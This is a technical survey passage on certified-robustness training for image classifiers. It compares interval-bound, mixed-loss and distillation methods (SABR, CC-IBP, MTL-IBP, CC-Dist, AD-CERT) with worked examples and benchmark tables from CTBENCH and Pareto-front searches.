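In CTBENCH, adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to IBP training on TinyImageNet raised clean accuracy from 25.7% to 26.8% and certified accuracy from 19.0% to 19.8%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a similar penalty lowered both. Over-regularisation is therefore not just a matter of the weights being too small. Box training may restrict how weights can combine while leaving a network free to overfit in other ways.

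The next table compares five methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT, a 2020 method, combines attacks with zonotope bounds and uses no interval bounds. IBP-R adds a weak interval-bound penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for these two come from earlier publications, so their training set-ups may differ from those of the other three methods.

| Radius | Training | Clean | Certified | Tightness |
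|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 81.2% | – | 0.001 |
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 69.3% | – | 0.007 |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

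At each radius, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises, but the size of the fall does not follow tightness closely. At a radius of 8/255, SABR and IBP have nearly the same tightness but differ by 6 points in clean accuracy.

COLT helps separate the effect of interval bounds from the effect of requiring provability in general. At 2/255, its clean accuracy is only 2.8 points below that of PGD, while IBP's is 18.2 points below. Most of the loss at this radius therefore occurs only with heavy use of interval bounds. COLT also certifies 9 points more than IBP. At 8/255, COLT is 17.6 points below PGD and IBP is 27.1 points below. COLT's interval bounds are still very loose at this radius, so over-regularisation by interval bounds cannot explain its loss. The loss may come from robustness itself, from the requirements of any provable method, or from the difficulty of optimising zonotope bounds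 at large radii, but these experiments do not separate the three.

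## Losses that mix an attack with an interval bound

SABR raised both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by applying the box analysis to only part of the perturbation region. Its training loss is therefore no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished weights regardless of how they were trained. Training can use any loss that produces an accurate network the verifier can certify.

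A low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust over the whole perturbation region. In the vulnerable variant of the example network, which has weights of 2.5 and −2.5 on $x_2$, an attack on the margin loss at ε = 0.25 stops at (0.75, 0). If SABR then analyses a box of radius 0.025 around (0.775, 0), its bounds are −0.875 for the margin of B and −0.125 for that of C. Both are negative, yet the network misclassifies the corner (0.75, 0.25), which lies outside the small box.

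A mixed loss penalises loose box bounds less than training on the full box does, so the bounds stay loose and the finished network also needs a more precise verifier. Training on the full box makes the box bounds tight enough to certify most of what can be certified, at least at large radii. Melis and colleagues first attack each correctly classified image. If the attack fails, they try box bounds, then CROWN, then a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of its lines, and finally branch and bound, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

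Certifying a network with branch and bound can take longer than training it. In De Palma's timings, training a network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with CC-IBP, one of the mixed losses described below, took 4.4 hours. Certifying the 10,000 test images would take about 20 hours, extrapolating from the first 500. At 8/255, where the loss gives the interval bound far more weight, certification would take only 1.7 hours. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to certify each new input in a real-time system.

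### Attacks inside the network: COLT and TAPS

Balunović and Vechev introduced COLT in 2020. It runs the attack on the values inside the network instead of on the pixels, and it trains in stages:

1. The analyser pushes the perturbation region through the first $k$ layers as a zonotope.
2. An attack searches this shape for the point that gives the highest loss after the remaining layers.
3. Training updates the remaining layers to lower the loss at that point, while the first $k$ layers stay fixed.
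4. The next stage moves the shape one layer deeper and repeats the process.

The loss at such a point can be above the true worst case, because the shape may contain values that no real input produces, or below it, because the attack may miss the shape's worst point. In the original example network, the zonotope after the hidden layer is exact, so an attack inside it can lower $h_1 + h_2$ to 1.5 and no further, which gives C its true worst margin, −0.25.

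TAPS, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, splits the network once. It propagates boxes through the first part, then uses an attack to search the resulting box for the point that is worst for the second part. TAPS also connects the gradients of the two parts, so the attack's result can adjust the early layers too, and training needs no stages. The attack's underestimate in the second part is meant to cancel some of the boxes' overestimate in the first.

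The example network is too shallow to benefit from TAPS. If TAPS splits it after the hidden layer, the box contains the point $h_1 = h_2 = 0.5$, and the attack finds it. The margin of C is then 0.25, the same as with merged boxes, because the only remaining layer is linear and boxes already bound it exactly. TAPS can improve on boxes only if the part after the split contains ReLUs.

It is also expensive, because it runs a separate attack for each class. Let $T$ be the time of an ordinary training step, $t$ the share of the first part, $M$ the number of attack steps and $K$ the number of classes. According to a comparison that Melis and colleagues extended from CTBENCH, a TAPS step takes

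$$2t + K(M+1)(T - t).$$

With a one-step attack and an even split, this is $11T$ for ten classes and $201T$ for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. SABR takes $(M+2)T$, or $3T$. STAPS, a variant that starts TAPS from SABR's small box, takes even longer.

### SABR on the example network

SABR begins with an ordinary attack on the pixels. It then moves the attacked point inwards, just far enough for a box of radius λε around it to fit inside the perturbation region:

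$$x_\lambda = x + \mathrm{clip}\big(x_{\text{adv}} - x,\; -(1-\lambda)\epsilon,\; (1-\lambda)\epsilon\big).$$

Finally, it runs the box analysis on the small box and takes the cross-entropy of the resulting margins.

At ε = 0.25 and λ = 0.4, the attacked point (0.75, 0) moves to (0.85, 0) and the small box has radius 0.1. Both hidden units then lie in [0.65, 1.05], and the bound on the margin of C is 1.25 − 1.3 = −0.05, between the true worst margin of −0.25 and the full box's bound of 0.25. For B the bound is −0.8, but an input in the full box reaches −0.5. The bound is too low because the small box leaves out the corner where B's margin is highest.

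The gradient of the bound on C with respect to each $x_1$ weight is −0.75 for the attack, the small box and the full box. With respect to the $x_2$ weights, its size is 0 for the attack, 0.1 for the small box and 0.25 for the full box. So λ controls how strongly training discourages the network from using $x_2$, without weakening the part of the gradient that makes C less likely to win.

### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP

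De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that much simpler mixtures work as well. Let $m_i$ be the margin of class $i$ at the attacked input and $u_i$ its box bound over the full region. CC-IBP (the letters stand for "convex combination") averages the margins and then takes the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{(1-\alpha)m_i + \alpha u_i}\Big).$$

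MTL-IBP takes the two cross-entropies first and averages those:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}.$$

Its name refers to multi-task learning, with resistance to attack and provability as the two tasks. A third version, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives $L_{\text{adv}}^{1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{bound}}^{\alpha}$.

In the example, the attack at (0.75, 0) gives margins of −1 for B and −0.25 for C, and merged boxes give −0.5 and 0.25. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the two margins for each class, which gives −0.75 for B and 0 for C.

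| Loss | Value at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Attack-based loss | 0.764 |
| True worst case | 0.869 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.900 |
| CC-IBP | 0.905 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.913 |
| Merged boxes | 1.061 |

All three mixtures are above the true worst case here, but they fall below it when α is less than 0.35 for MTL-IBP, 0.38 for CC-IBP and 0.39 for Exp-IBP.

The CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins. CC-IBP takes the cross-entropy of a weighted average of the attack and IBP margins, while MTL-IBP takes the same weighted average of the two cross-entropies. The two losses are equal only when α is 0 or 1, or when cross-entropy is linear between the two sets of margins. Exp-IBP never exceeds MTL-IBP either, because a weighted geometric mean is at most the corresponding arithmetic mean.

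The three losses differ little in the example but widely when the box bound is very loose. Suppose there are two classes, the wrong class has a margin of −5 under attack and a box bound of 100, and α is 0.01. CC-IBP mixes these into a margin of −3.95, which gives a loss of 0.02. MTL-IBP adds 1% of a loss of 100, which gives 1.01, and Exp-IBP gives 0.007. The same α penalises a loose bound far more in MTL-IBP than in CC-IBP because the bound always contributes in proportion to its size, whereas in CC-IBP a comfortable margin under attack can offset it.

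This fits the weights that worked best on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. De Palma and colleagues got good results from MTL-IBP with α between 0.001 and 0.01, from CC-IBP with α around 0.01, and from Exp-IBP only with α in a narrow range around 0.1.

With λ = α = 0.4, CC-IBP's mixed margins in the example are −0.8 and −0.05, the same as SABR's bounds. The two methods agree whenever every ReLU is on throughout the region and the attack moves each pixel by the full ε or not at all. The box bound on a margin is then the margin at the centre plus a term proportional to the radius, so shrinking the box has the same effect as averaging the attack's margin with the full box's bound. The methods differ when some ReLUs are unstable over the full box but stable over the small one.

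Earlier work used similar losses. Gowal and colleagues averaged the box loss with the clean loss instead of the attack loss, and they changed the weights during training, whereas De Palma and colleagues keep α constant and raise only the radius. The loss formula alone does not determine the result. In 2021 Fan and Li weighted the attack and box losses equally on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in a staged procedure like COLT's, and box bounds certified 26.2% of the test images. De Palma and colleagues used the same weights without stages, with the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues, and box bounds certified 34.6%.

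The attack part often takes little compute. Most of the experiments use a single step from a random start, with a step so large that nearly every pixel ends up at the edge of its range. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the attack takes eight steps and, according to De Palma's description of the set-up, searches a region with 2.1 times the nominal radius. The attacked image can therefore lie outside the region that the verifier later checks, so in this setting even the attack part need not be a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

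### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses $L_\alpha$ expressive if it satisfies three conditions:

- For every α between 0 and 1, $L_\alpha$ is at least the attack-based loss and at most the bound-based loss.
- It is continuous in α and increases with it.
- It equals the attack-based loss at α = 0 and the bound-based loss at α = 1.

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP all qualify. SABR also qualifies, with λ as α, because each small box contains the attacked point and lies inside the box for any larger λ. The bounds can therefore only rise as λ grows. The original IBP loss does not qualify, since it mixes the bound with the clean loss.

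De Palma and colleagues hypothesize that a loss is effective because of this range, and that its exact formula matters much less. Results on TinyImageNet support the claim about the formula. The best published result for SABR had been 29.0% clean and 21.4% certified accuracy. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR, it reached 38.7% and 25.9%, close to their 38.6% and 26.4% for CC-IBP. Tuning therefore accounted for nearly all of the new losses' apparent advantage over SABR.

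IBP-R, which adds a penalty on unstable ReLUs to adversarial training, is not expressive, because it cannot approach the pure box loss. When De Palma ran it in the same code as CC-IBP, its certified accuracy on TinyImageNet was 26.0%, compared with 26.5% for CC-IBP, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it was 2.7 points behind. But at 8/255 the best published certified accuracy for IBP-R is 27.6%, well below the roughly 35% that expressive losses reach. Being able to approach the pure box loss therefore seems to matter most at large radii, where the best networks need a loss close to it.

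#### Choosing the mixing weight

The best α depends on the verifier as well as the data. A weaker verifier needs a network with tighter bounds, and so a larger α. At 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, the best α was about 0.5 for all three mixtures, roughly 50 times the best for CC-IBP at 2/255. As α rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, but certified accuracy under branch and bound could rise and then fall, because a very small α leaves the network too hard to verify and a large one restricts it too much.

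Tuning α properly can take too much computation on large datasets, because each candidate network needs its own certification run. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only for networks with α of at least 0.05, and CC-IBP reached 19.6% clean and 11.9% certified accuracy. De Palma later lowered α to 0.005 and reached 25.9% and 13.7%. He credits the smaller α, though his network's last hidden layer was also twice as wide. Both sets of results come from settings chosen on the same images used for the final evaluation, which is common in this field but makes the reported accuracies somewhat optimistic.

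#### Whether a closer approximation helps

SABR and TAPS were designed to approximate the worst-case loss more closely than boxes do, on the assumption that a better approximation trains a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this assumption by holding out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and training on the rest with several values of α. They could not compute the exact worst-case loss, so they used an upper bound on it, which they obtained by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin for 100 held-out images. They defined the best network as the one with the lowest sum of this bound and the clean loss.

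The network whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss was not always the best. The best networks' training losses were above the branch-and-bound loss on average at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Because the branch-and-bound loss is never below the true worst-case loss, the losses at 2/255 were also too high on average compared with the true worst case, while those at 8/255 could still be close to it. The experiment covers few images and one dataset, but it gives a reason to choose α by the accuracy of the trained network instead of by how well the loss approximates the worst case.

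### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Networks trained only on attacks are more accurate than certified ones but almost impossible to verify. Two methods from 2026 use distillation, with such a network as the teacher and a certified network of the same architecture as the student. They differ in which of the teacher's values the student is trained to match.

#### CC-Dist: matching features

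CC-Dist, which De Palma published in February 2026, matches the features, meaning the values that enter the last layer. Let $t_j$ be the teacher's feature $j$ on the unperturbed image. For the student, CC-Dist mixes the feature at the attacked input with the box bounds on that feature, using the same α as CC-IBP:

$$\underline{h}_j^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h_j(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{h}_j, \qquad \overline{h}_j^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h_j(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\overline{h}_j.$$

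It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's value to whichever end of this interval is further away. With $w$ features, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CC}} + \frac{5}{w}\sum_{j=1}^{w} \max\Big\{\big(\underline{h}_j^\alpha - t_j\big)^2,\ \big(\overline{h}_j^\alpha - t_j\big)^2\Big\}.$$

In the example with α = 0.5, both hidden units equal 0.75 at the attacked input and have the box [0.5, 1.5], so their mixed interval is [0.625, 1.125]. If the teacher's features are both 1, the lower end is further from 1 than the upper end, and each unit adds 0.14 to the sum. The penalty therefore pushes the lower ends up, which also improves the margins. Passing the mixed intervals through the merged last layer gives −0.75 for B and 0 for C, which are the margins CC-IBP uses. De Palma proves that the two always match when the last layer is linear, so both parts of the loss act on the same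 quantities.

The table gives averages over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy.

| Setting | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5 ± 0.3% | 64.4 ± 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9 ± 0.4% | 35.1 ± 0.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5 ± 0.2% | 27.6 ± 0.2% |
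| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6 ± 0.2% | 14.1 ± 0.2% |

The teacher raises clean accuracy by 1 to 2.6 points in every setting. Certified accuracy rises by about a point on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and by half a point on the reduced ImageNet, but the change at 8/255 is well within the noise. On the reduced ImageNet, the earlier change to α and layer width brought a larger gain than the teacher.

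The same penalty also helps SABR and MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, it raised their clean accuracy by 2.8 and 2.7 points, and their certified accuracy by 0.9 points each, though only the MTL-IBP gain in certified accuracy was clearly larger than the variation between runs. At a radius of 8/255, it gave neither loss a measurable gain. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at that radius. Another explanation he gives is that the student resembles its teacher much less there than at 2/255.

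CC-Dist needs a robust teacher, even though it uses only the teacher's features on unperturbed images. At 2/255, using a teacher from ordinary training instead barely changed clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy from 64.6% to 62.5%, below the 63.5% that CC-IBP reached without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer residual network with 50.9% clean accuracy produced a worse student than the usual seven-layer teacher with 47.2%. That comparison is not conclusive, because the larger teacher had trained for 30 epochs and the smaller one for 100.

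Training the teacher adds little time on CIFAR-10, but the total training time rises by almost 70% on TinyImageNet and 40% on the reduced ImageNet. The students also take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to certify as networks trained with CC-IBP.

#### AD-CERT: matching output probabilities

Melis and colleagues introduced AD-CERT in June 2026. It has the form of MTL-IBP, but the student's attack part uses the teacher's probabilities as its target instead of the correct label:

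$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}.$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are the same. The attack targets the student, while the teacher gets the unperturbed image. The teacher does not affect the box part.

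The gradient of the KL term with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example, the student's probabilities at (0.75, 0) are 0.47 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.36 for C. With the correct label as target, the gradient on A's logit is 0.47 − 1 = −0.53. If the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the gradient is −0.23. It reaches zero when the student matches the teacher, which here means a margin of $\log(0.2/0.7) \approx -1.25$ for C. With ordinary labels the gradient never reaches zero, because a larger gap between the logits always lowers the cross-entropy. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother, but they do not measure this.

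Robustness transfers much better when the student matches the teacher at attacked inputs. In a test at 2/255 without the box part, a student that did so had 73.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 30.7% for one that matched the teacher only on unperturbed images.

AD-CERT is not expressive in the strict sense, because its attack part is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues still report higher certified accuracy for AD-CERT than for CC-Dist on all three benchmarks they compared, by up to 5.4 points when they trained both methods in their own set-up. The next table shows that comparison alongside the best published result for each method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

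| Setting | AD-CERT, shared set-up | CC-Dist, shared set-up | AD-CERT, published best | CC-Dist, published best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.20% | 81.04 / 59.80% | 79.21 / 65.08% | 81.55 / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49 / 35.60% | 54.32 / 34.55% | 53.69 / 35.84% | 55.13 / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38 / 27.68% | 43.79 / 23.57% | 40.06 / 28.19% | 43.78 / 27.88% |

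AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 4.1 points on TinyImageNet. Most of each lead comes from CC-Dist scoring 4 to 5 points lower than in De Palma's own experiments. Against CC-Dist's published figures, AD-CERT leads by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and its clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower.

On TinyImageNet, the retrained CC-Dist networks matched the published clean accuracy and were slightly more accurate under AutoAttack, so the deficit is entirely in what the verifier could prove. Melis and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT and acknowledge that further tuning might help CC-Dist. They point to the teacher as the main remaining difference from De Palma's set-up, since α and the weight penalty were the same. But the verifier also differed. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image, while Melis and colleagues limited the branch-and-bound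 stage to 400. A shorter limit would hurt CC-Dist more if its networks take longer to certify, but nobody has tested this.

Melis and colleagues tested several teachers only at 8/255. CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.8% to 34.8% across these teachers, and AD-CERT was ahead with every one, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. AD-CERT averaged 35.8% over three runs at this radius, with a spread of 0.15 points, compared with De Palma's six-run average of 35.1% for CC-Dist. The evidence for a real advantage is therefore strongest at 8/255, where the claimed lead is smallest. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's two results, obtained with different settings, differ by 0.5 points, which is more than its lead over the published CC-Dist result.

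The two works also seem to disagree about whether to match features or outputs. De Palma tried matching outputs and found it worse, with 63.7% certified accuracy at 2/255 compared with 64.6% for features. But he matched the teacher to CC-IBP's mixed margins, which include the box bounds, whereas AD-CERT matches it to the student's output at the attacked input alone. AD-CERT may therefore benefit from leaving the bounds out of the matching term. Leaving them out did not help when matching features. In single runs at 2/255, matching features only at the attacked input gave 64.2% certified accuracy, slightly below the 64.6% for CC-Dist. Neither work makes this comparison for outputs.

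## How large the trade-off is in current benchmarks

Discrepancies like the one over AD-CERT's lead are common in the literature, because a certified accuracy depends on much more than the training loss.

### What a certified accuracy depends on

The choice of verifier can change a result completely. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 with box bounds, CROWN-IBP, and MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. The last column gives the share of images on which their attacks failed, which is an upper limit on the share any verifier can certify.

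| Training | Box bounds | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

MTL-IBP ranks first when MN-BaB verifies the networks, but last by a wide margin when box bounds are used. A perfect verifier could raise MTL-IBP's MN-BaB result by at most 3.3 points and IBP's by at most 0.1. Networks trained with mixed losses need the stronger verifier partly because they have more unstable ReLUs, which are those that box bounds cannot prove stay active or stay inactive. In the MTL-IBP network 3.4% of the ReLUs were unstable, compared with 1.3% in the IBP network. Branch and bound may have to split on any of these.

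The choice between two strong verifiers hardly matters. MN-BaB and OVAL, the branch-and-bound system that De Palma uses, gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 test images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

A longer verification time limit per image raises the certified accuracies but rarely changes which network is ahead. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10, they recovered nearly the same set of best networks, and the total verification time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 hours to 227. They therefore suggest using short limits to compare networks and long ones only for the final figures.

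Tuning can matter as much as a new method. The published certified accuracy of IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 93.1%. Mao and colleagues got 93.2% with the same settings in their own code, and 93.8% with better settings. The best previously published result of any newer method in their comparison was 93.6%.

Most studies use the same architecture, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and over 10 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues also tried narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions at 2/255. The wide version did very well, but for SABR more than half of the best networks had the standard width. This test had a 300-second limit, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

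Researchers also have to choose how to balance clean and certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of the two and published a network with 80.1% clean and 63.2% certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone and published one with 78.8% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy.

### Equal conditions in CTBENCH

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove most of these differences. They implemented every method in one code base, trained CNN7 throughout, and gave MN-BaB up to 1,000 seconds for each image that box bounds and CROWN-IBP could not certify. They also corrected two faults in how earlier code used batch normalisation. Some programs computed the statistics on parts of a batch, and some changed them between the attack and the clean pass, so the two parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks.

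The results for each method come from a grid search over settings, including the penalty on the size of the network's weights, the coefficient of the clean loss and sometimes the training radius. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.5 / – | 99.5 / – | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
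| PGD | 99.5 / ≈0 | 99.4 / ≈0 | 88.7 / ≈0 | 78.7 / ≈0 | 46.8 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.9 / 98.2 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 99.1 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.9 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |

The "≈0" entries for PGD are based on ten images per setting, none of which the verifier could certify in time. De Palma's larger test supports these entries on CIFAR-10 but not on TinyImageNet, where he certified 17.4% of the images for a similar network. If that is the true share, all ten images would still fail certification about 15% of the time, so the TinyImageNet entry is probably too low.

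The trade-off is negligible on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1 but severe on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP loses 12 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with standard training at a radius of 2/255, and 37 points at 8/255. The share of correctly classified images that the verifier certifies also falls, from 82% at 2/255 to 65% at 8/255.

At 8/255, the networks trained with PGD and MTL-IBP have nearly the same accuracy under attack (35.9% and 36.0%). EDAC, a newer and stronger form of adversarial training that CTBENCH includes as a second baseline, reaches 42.5% under attack and 79.0% on clean images.

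#### How much of the newer methods' lead remained

The older methods gained more from the common set-up than the newer ones did. The next table shows how much higher MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is than IBP's.

| Setting | Lead in earlier publications | Lead in CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 points | 8.4 points |
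| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 points | 7.9 points |

The lead remained where it had been large but nearly disappeared where it had been half a point. Over three random seeds at 8/255, IBP averaged 35.0% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.2%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. The newer methods still have higher clean accuracy at that radius, where MTL-IBP is almost 6 points ahead of IBP.

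The networks also fail on largely the same images. At 8/255, none of the six certified methods in CTBENCH could certify 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, and all six could certify 2,268. If the failures were independent, about 766 images would be certified by none of the methods and about 18 by all six. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that some images are intrinsically harder, which would help explain why such different losses reach nearly the same total.

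### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

Comparing one network per method can still mislead if the methods balance clean and certified accuracy differently. Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one. A method's Pareto front consists of its networks that none of the others dominate, so along the front one accuracy rises only if the other falls.

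Finding the front requires training many networks. Kaulen and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the strength of the attack, the mixing weight and several other settings at once, in four steps:

1. Train ten networks with random settings.
2. Fit a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to each of the two accuracies. It predicts the accuracy for untried settings and how uncertain that prediction is.
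3. Train the next network with the settings that promise the largest expected growth in the area under the front. A network with 80% clean and 64% certified accuracy covers an 80-by-64 rectangle, and a new network counts only for the area it adds.
4. Update the models and repeat until 100 networks are trained, then combine the results of three such runs.

Complete verification of all 300 networks would take far too long, so during the search they used a proxy for certified accuracy, the share of images that box bounds, CROWN-IBP or full CROWN can certify. They ran α,β-CROWN only on networks on the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and verified only one network from each nearly identical group.

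The proxy predicts the final result well at large radii, but its reliability at small radii is doubtful. Among networks verified both ways, the rank correlation between proxy and final result was at least 0.84 for every method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, over ten networks. The search also excluded networks below 40% certified accuracy at 2/255. CROWN-IBP certified only 23.3% of images for the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH, so unless full CROWN did much better, the search would have rejected one of the best networks then known. The true fronts at small radii may therefore be better than the ones the search found.

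Even so, the search found better networks than CTBENCH in most settings. The table shows two points from each front, again with clean accuracy first.

| Setting | Method | CTBENCH | Front, more certified | Front, more clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 71.4 / 55.5 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 76.8 / 59.9 |
| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 82.0 / 64.1 |
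| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 80.0 / 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 55.3 / 34.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 | 34.2 / 20.8 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 | 32.4 / 20.7 |
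| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 | 39.8 / 30.5 |

CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, partly from tuning and partly from training without loss fusion, a shortcut that CTBENCH used. Kaulen and colleagues left it out in this setting because the results were better without it. For plain IBP, much of the improvement came from giving the clean loss more weight for longer, a part of the original method that later work had dropped.

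#### Where SABR and MTL-IBP lead

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the networks on the combined front with the highest clean accuracy come from SABR, and those with the highest certified accuracy come from MTL-IBP. The difference is small on CIFAR-10, where SABR has 2 points more clean accuracy and about 0.4 points less certified accuracy. The difference is clearer on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 1.8 points higher.

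At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. Among the points Kaulen and colleagues list, SABR has the highest clean accuracy and IBP the highest certified accuracy. This does not match their description of IBP and CROWN-IBP as better at higher clean accuracies and the two newer methods as better at higher certified accuracies. The top certified figures differ by less than the half point that they treat as noise. On MNIST at 0.3, the methods are just as close.

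#### What this changes in the CTBENCH rankings

CTBENCH's broad conclusions hold. Mixed losses are well ahead of IBP at small radii, and certified accuracy barely depends on the method at large radii. At 8/255, the better-tuned IBP networks also close much of the gap in clean accuracy. IBP reaches 52.6% clean accuracy, within 2 points of MTL-IBP, and 35.1% certified accuracy, within 0.2 points.

The ranking of individual methods is less reliable. On TinyImageNet, CTBENCH placed SABR below CROWN-IBP and almost 7 points below MTL-IBP, but in the Pareto search SABR was almost 7 points above CROWN-IBP. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues started from SABR's published box size and tried only larger ones, ending with a box 0.4 times the size of the full region. De Palma used a box 0.004 times the size and reached 41.1% clean and 26.5% certified accuracy, so most of SABR's deficit in CTBENCH probably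 came from the choice of box size.

Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 and varied only the mixing weight α, over 20 values. Compared by CROWN bounds, the full search did about as well as this at 8/255 and in places better at 2/255. The full search needs no good starting point, but someone who already has one could trace most of the front with far less computation by varying only α.

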